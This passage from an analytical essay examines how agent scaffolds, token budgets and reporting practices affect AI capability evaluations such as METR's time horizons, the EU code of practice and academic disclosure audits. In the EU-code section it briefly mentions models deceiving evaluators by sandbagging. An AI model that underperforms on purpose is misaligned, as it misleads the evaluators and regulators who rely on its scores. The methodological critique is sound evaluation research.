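But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two scaffolds perform equally. The 50.7% for Opus 4.5 means that the two estimates were nearly the same, but it doesn't measure how precise they were. If the standard error of each comparison is a factor of 1.28, Claude Code's true horizon could be anywhere from 38% shorter than ReAct's to 62% longer. For GPT-5, the 14.5% result puts Codex about one standard error behind Triframe, so with the same standard error, its true horizon could be anywhere from about half of Triframe's to 1.25 times as long. To claim that two scaffolds are equivalent,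 an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, as Gringras did for safety scores, and show that the whole interval falls inside it.

Token limits could have held the developers' scaffolds back. Agents using the same model had the same budget, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR plotted how each agent's result would change if every run still unfinished at a given number of tokens counted as a failure. Claude Code's curve hadn't clearly levelled off, so METR retested the agent with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. This is good evidence that Claude Code wasn't short of tokens, since it still had no clear lead with four times ReAct's budget. METR was less worried about Codex's curve and didn't retest that agent with more tokens.

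METR also looked for technical faults by reading transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the general scaffold. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR re-scored those runs. Because METR checked only these tasks, the corrections could raise scores for Claude Code and Codex but not for ReAct or Triframe. This makes the finding that Claude Code and Codex did not outperform the general scaffolds more convincing, but it would bias a test of whether the scaffolds perform equally well.

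The test also favours METR's scaffolds because each developer's scaffold was compared with what seems to be the better of two general ones. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If these rankings were partly luck, the same luck affects the comparison.

The developers' scaffolds were also less well adapted to the test. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but nobody answers the agents during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more "if you want". METR thought that small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, could improve their performance moderately. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, giving up early with tokens left is a spurious failure, which evaluators should fix before they trust a score.

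The result also doesn't show that the components of these scaffolds are useless. Compared with ReAct, Claude Code has subagents, much longer prompts and instructions to keep a to-do list, and their effects could cancel out. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. If the to-do list encourages this, it might lower the score while the subagents raise it. Separating these effects would require an ablation of Claude Code.

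### Scaffolds behind the time-horizon trend

METR's time horizons are among the most cited evidence of how fast AI is improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Each point on this trend measures a model running in a scaffold, and METR hasn't kept the scaffold constant, though people usually read the trend as progress in models.

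Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that most models in the original measurements ran in a scaffold called Modular, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. Modular is very similar to ReAct. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did less for the others. Extra tuning makes the trend in time horizons steeper if it goes to a recent model and flatter if it goes to an old one. METR treats the horizons as reasonable lower bounds, but even if every bound is valid, the trend line can have the wrong slope when some bounds are closer to the true horizon than others.

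METR's current practice of choosing a scaffold for each new model could have the same effect if the chosen scaffolds keep improving. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Suppose better scaffolds made the latest horizons 1.5 times as long as the old scaffolds would have. The models themselves would then account for a 6.7-fold increase, which is a doubling time of 4.4 months. Scaffolds would have to improve enormously to account for most of the trend, and METR found no sign of that for Claude Code or Codex in its February test. But they could plausibly change the estimated doubling time by a few weeks, which matters to anyone using the trend to forecast when a model will reach a threshold.

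Measurements of scaffold progress over time would allow a correction, but there are few. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared specialised scaffolds with a general one from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but concluded that they had too little data over time to say how scaffolds have improved. They also note that their results depend on the baseline, since many of these scaffolds would look far better compared with an agent without tools.

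Running every model in one fixed scaffold would not solve the problem either. If Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, using either scaffold for both favours one model. A single scaffold also isn't possible for the oldest models. When METR moved to new tasks and software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models (METR, 2026). It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly because they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold that handles tool calls. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is some evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the details of METR's setup.

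A better check is to run an older and a newer model in both an older and a newer scaffold. Comparing the four scores would show how much of the growth comes from the model, the scaffold, and the newer model's ability to use the newer scaffold. METR's February test doesn't provide these four scores because its two models had no scaffold in common. The preliminary measurements of both models in ReAct and Triframe come close to providing them.

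Scaffold changes may affect model rankings less than they affect absolute scores. A study by Ndzomga, summarised by Starace, covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Predictions of absolute scores got worse when the scaffold changed, but the order of the models stayed stable. That stability helps people choose between models, but it doesn't help them compare a score with a threshold.

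A main author on METR's original study stood by the core results but warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026). The warning came after horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months.

### The EU code and developers' own reports

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. This is meant to minimise the risk that the evaluation brings out too little of the model's ability, and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The appendix lists scaffolding, tools, test-time compute, rate limits, prompt engineering and fine-tuning as possible means.

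The appendix also requires developers, at a minimum, to match both the elicitation abilities of the malicious users in the relevant risk scenario and the way they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. Expected use includes products that the developer is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models that the developer can't rule out for its own.

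The appendix doesn't require ablations. A developer can comply by using a single strong scaffold without knowing which parts make it strong. That is reasonable for a rule meant to prevent underestimating danger, because an inability argument depends on the best score the model can reach, not on how each part of the scaffold contributes to it. But the second standard makes it necessary to compare whole scaffolds. If customers will use a model in Claude Code and the developer tests it in ReAct, the developer needs evidence that ReAct brings out at least as much of the model's ability. METR's February test is the right kind of experiment, but the developer would also need an interval narrow enough to rule out an important difference.

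Developers sometimes publish evidence about components voluntarily, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss. But Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not even specify the role of scaffolds. Developers seem to be getting less transparent in general. *Frontier Lag* cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose and whose average score fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases.

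Outside groups have proposed standards to reverse this. The *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR staff contributed to two of them: STREAM, on what companies should report about their evaluations, and AEF-1, on third-party evaluations.

### What academic papers disclose

*Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, audits how well academic papers describe the AI systems they evaluate. The September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A language model extracted the information, and two people coded a sample of papers to check it. The audit used the full text as well as the abstract for 4,766 papers.

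Only 18.4% of the full texts give the evaluation date. Of 524 papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) disclose whether it was on. Readers of the other 413 can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or a switched-off setting. Yet by the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts contain conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, which Gringras and Salahshoor discuss, found the same pattern in 159 medical papers from leading journals. The papers usually named the model but often left out the configuration around it. Of the 159, 96.9% gave the model's version, about half gave the exact prompt, 15.1% dealt with the randomness of the model's output, and 6.3% disclosed whether the model had web access.

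The audit's best-known figure is less solid. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't give an evaluation date, so the audit usually assumed that the work took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This smaller figure may not hold for the other papers, because authors who are careful enough to report a date may also choose better models.

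Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several weak choices might compound. They estimate what fraction of the best performance remains after each choice, such as a weaker model, no tools or a simpler scaffold, and multiply the fractions to get about 12%. As they acknowledge, multiplying assumes that the choices don't interact. The fractions for scaffolds and tools also include a change of model. The scaffold fraction, 0.53, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tool fraction, 0.69, compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. The 12% therefore can't be used to estimate what scaffolds and tools contribute.

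### Reporting templates

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item disclosure checklist that covers the exact version of the model, the date, the reasoning mode and effort, tool access, the scaffold, the prompting strategy and the sampling settings. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. They see an eight-item checklist for software engineering research, by Baltes and colleagues, as addressing the same problem. Its items include the architecture of the tools around the model, the prompts and logs, and the baseline models.

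*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* (2026) provides a reporting template for agents. Its framework divides an agent's performance among the model, the scaffold and the "world reference", which is the external information available to the agent. Authors using the template report the system's identity, policy, budget and trace. For an ablation, a complete report would let readers check whether two configurations differ in only one component and had equal budgets.

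The study applies the template to public reports that AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics, and finds that the reports omit information needed to separate the model's contribution from its environment's. Agents that work on such problems often split a claim into subgoals and check each step with a proof assistant such as Lean, which verifies formal proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show whether the model could have found the proof without the subgoals, the checker's error messages or the library of existing theorems.

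An ablation could answer that question, but it is hard to do well on a newly solved problem. One success doesn't establish a success rate, so a failure without the library might just be bad luck. Researchers would have to repeat the attempt many times with and without it. They would also need to keep the published proof out of the model's training data and search results, or later attempts might copy it. Running the reduced versions before publication, with the same model and budget, avoids the risk of copying.

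The table compares what each set of rules requires.

| Rules | Disclosure | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2024 guidelines | Reasons for failures, warning signs, a declaration that no easy improvement is known | Improvement on a development set, comparison of available scaffolds or a justified choice, a check on a reference model |
| EU code, Appendix 3.2 | Not the subject of this appendix | Elicitation that matches relevant attackers and expected use |
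| VERSIO-AI | Model version, date, reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompts, sampling | None |
| Identity, policy, budget and trace | Four aspects of the agent system | None |

None of these rules requires a developer to remove a component and measure the change. One likely reason is the number of runs this takes, even without the full factorial designs described earlier. At about 1,000 runs per configuration, METR would need another 5,000 to remove each of five components in turn. Testing the model in a second complete scaffold would need only 1,000 additional runs. This would not show which component matters, but unlike a checklist, it would give readers some idea of how much the score depends on the scaffold.
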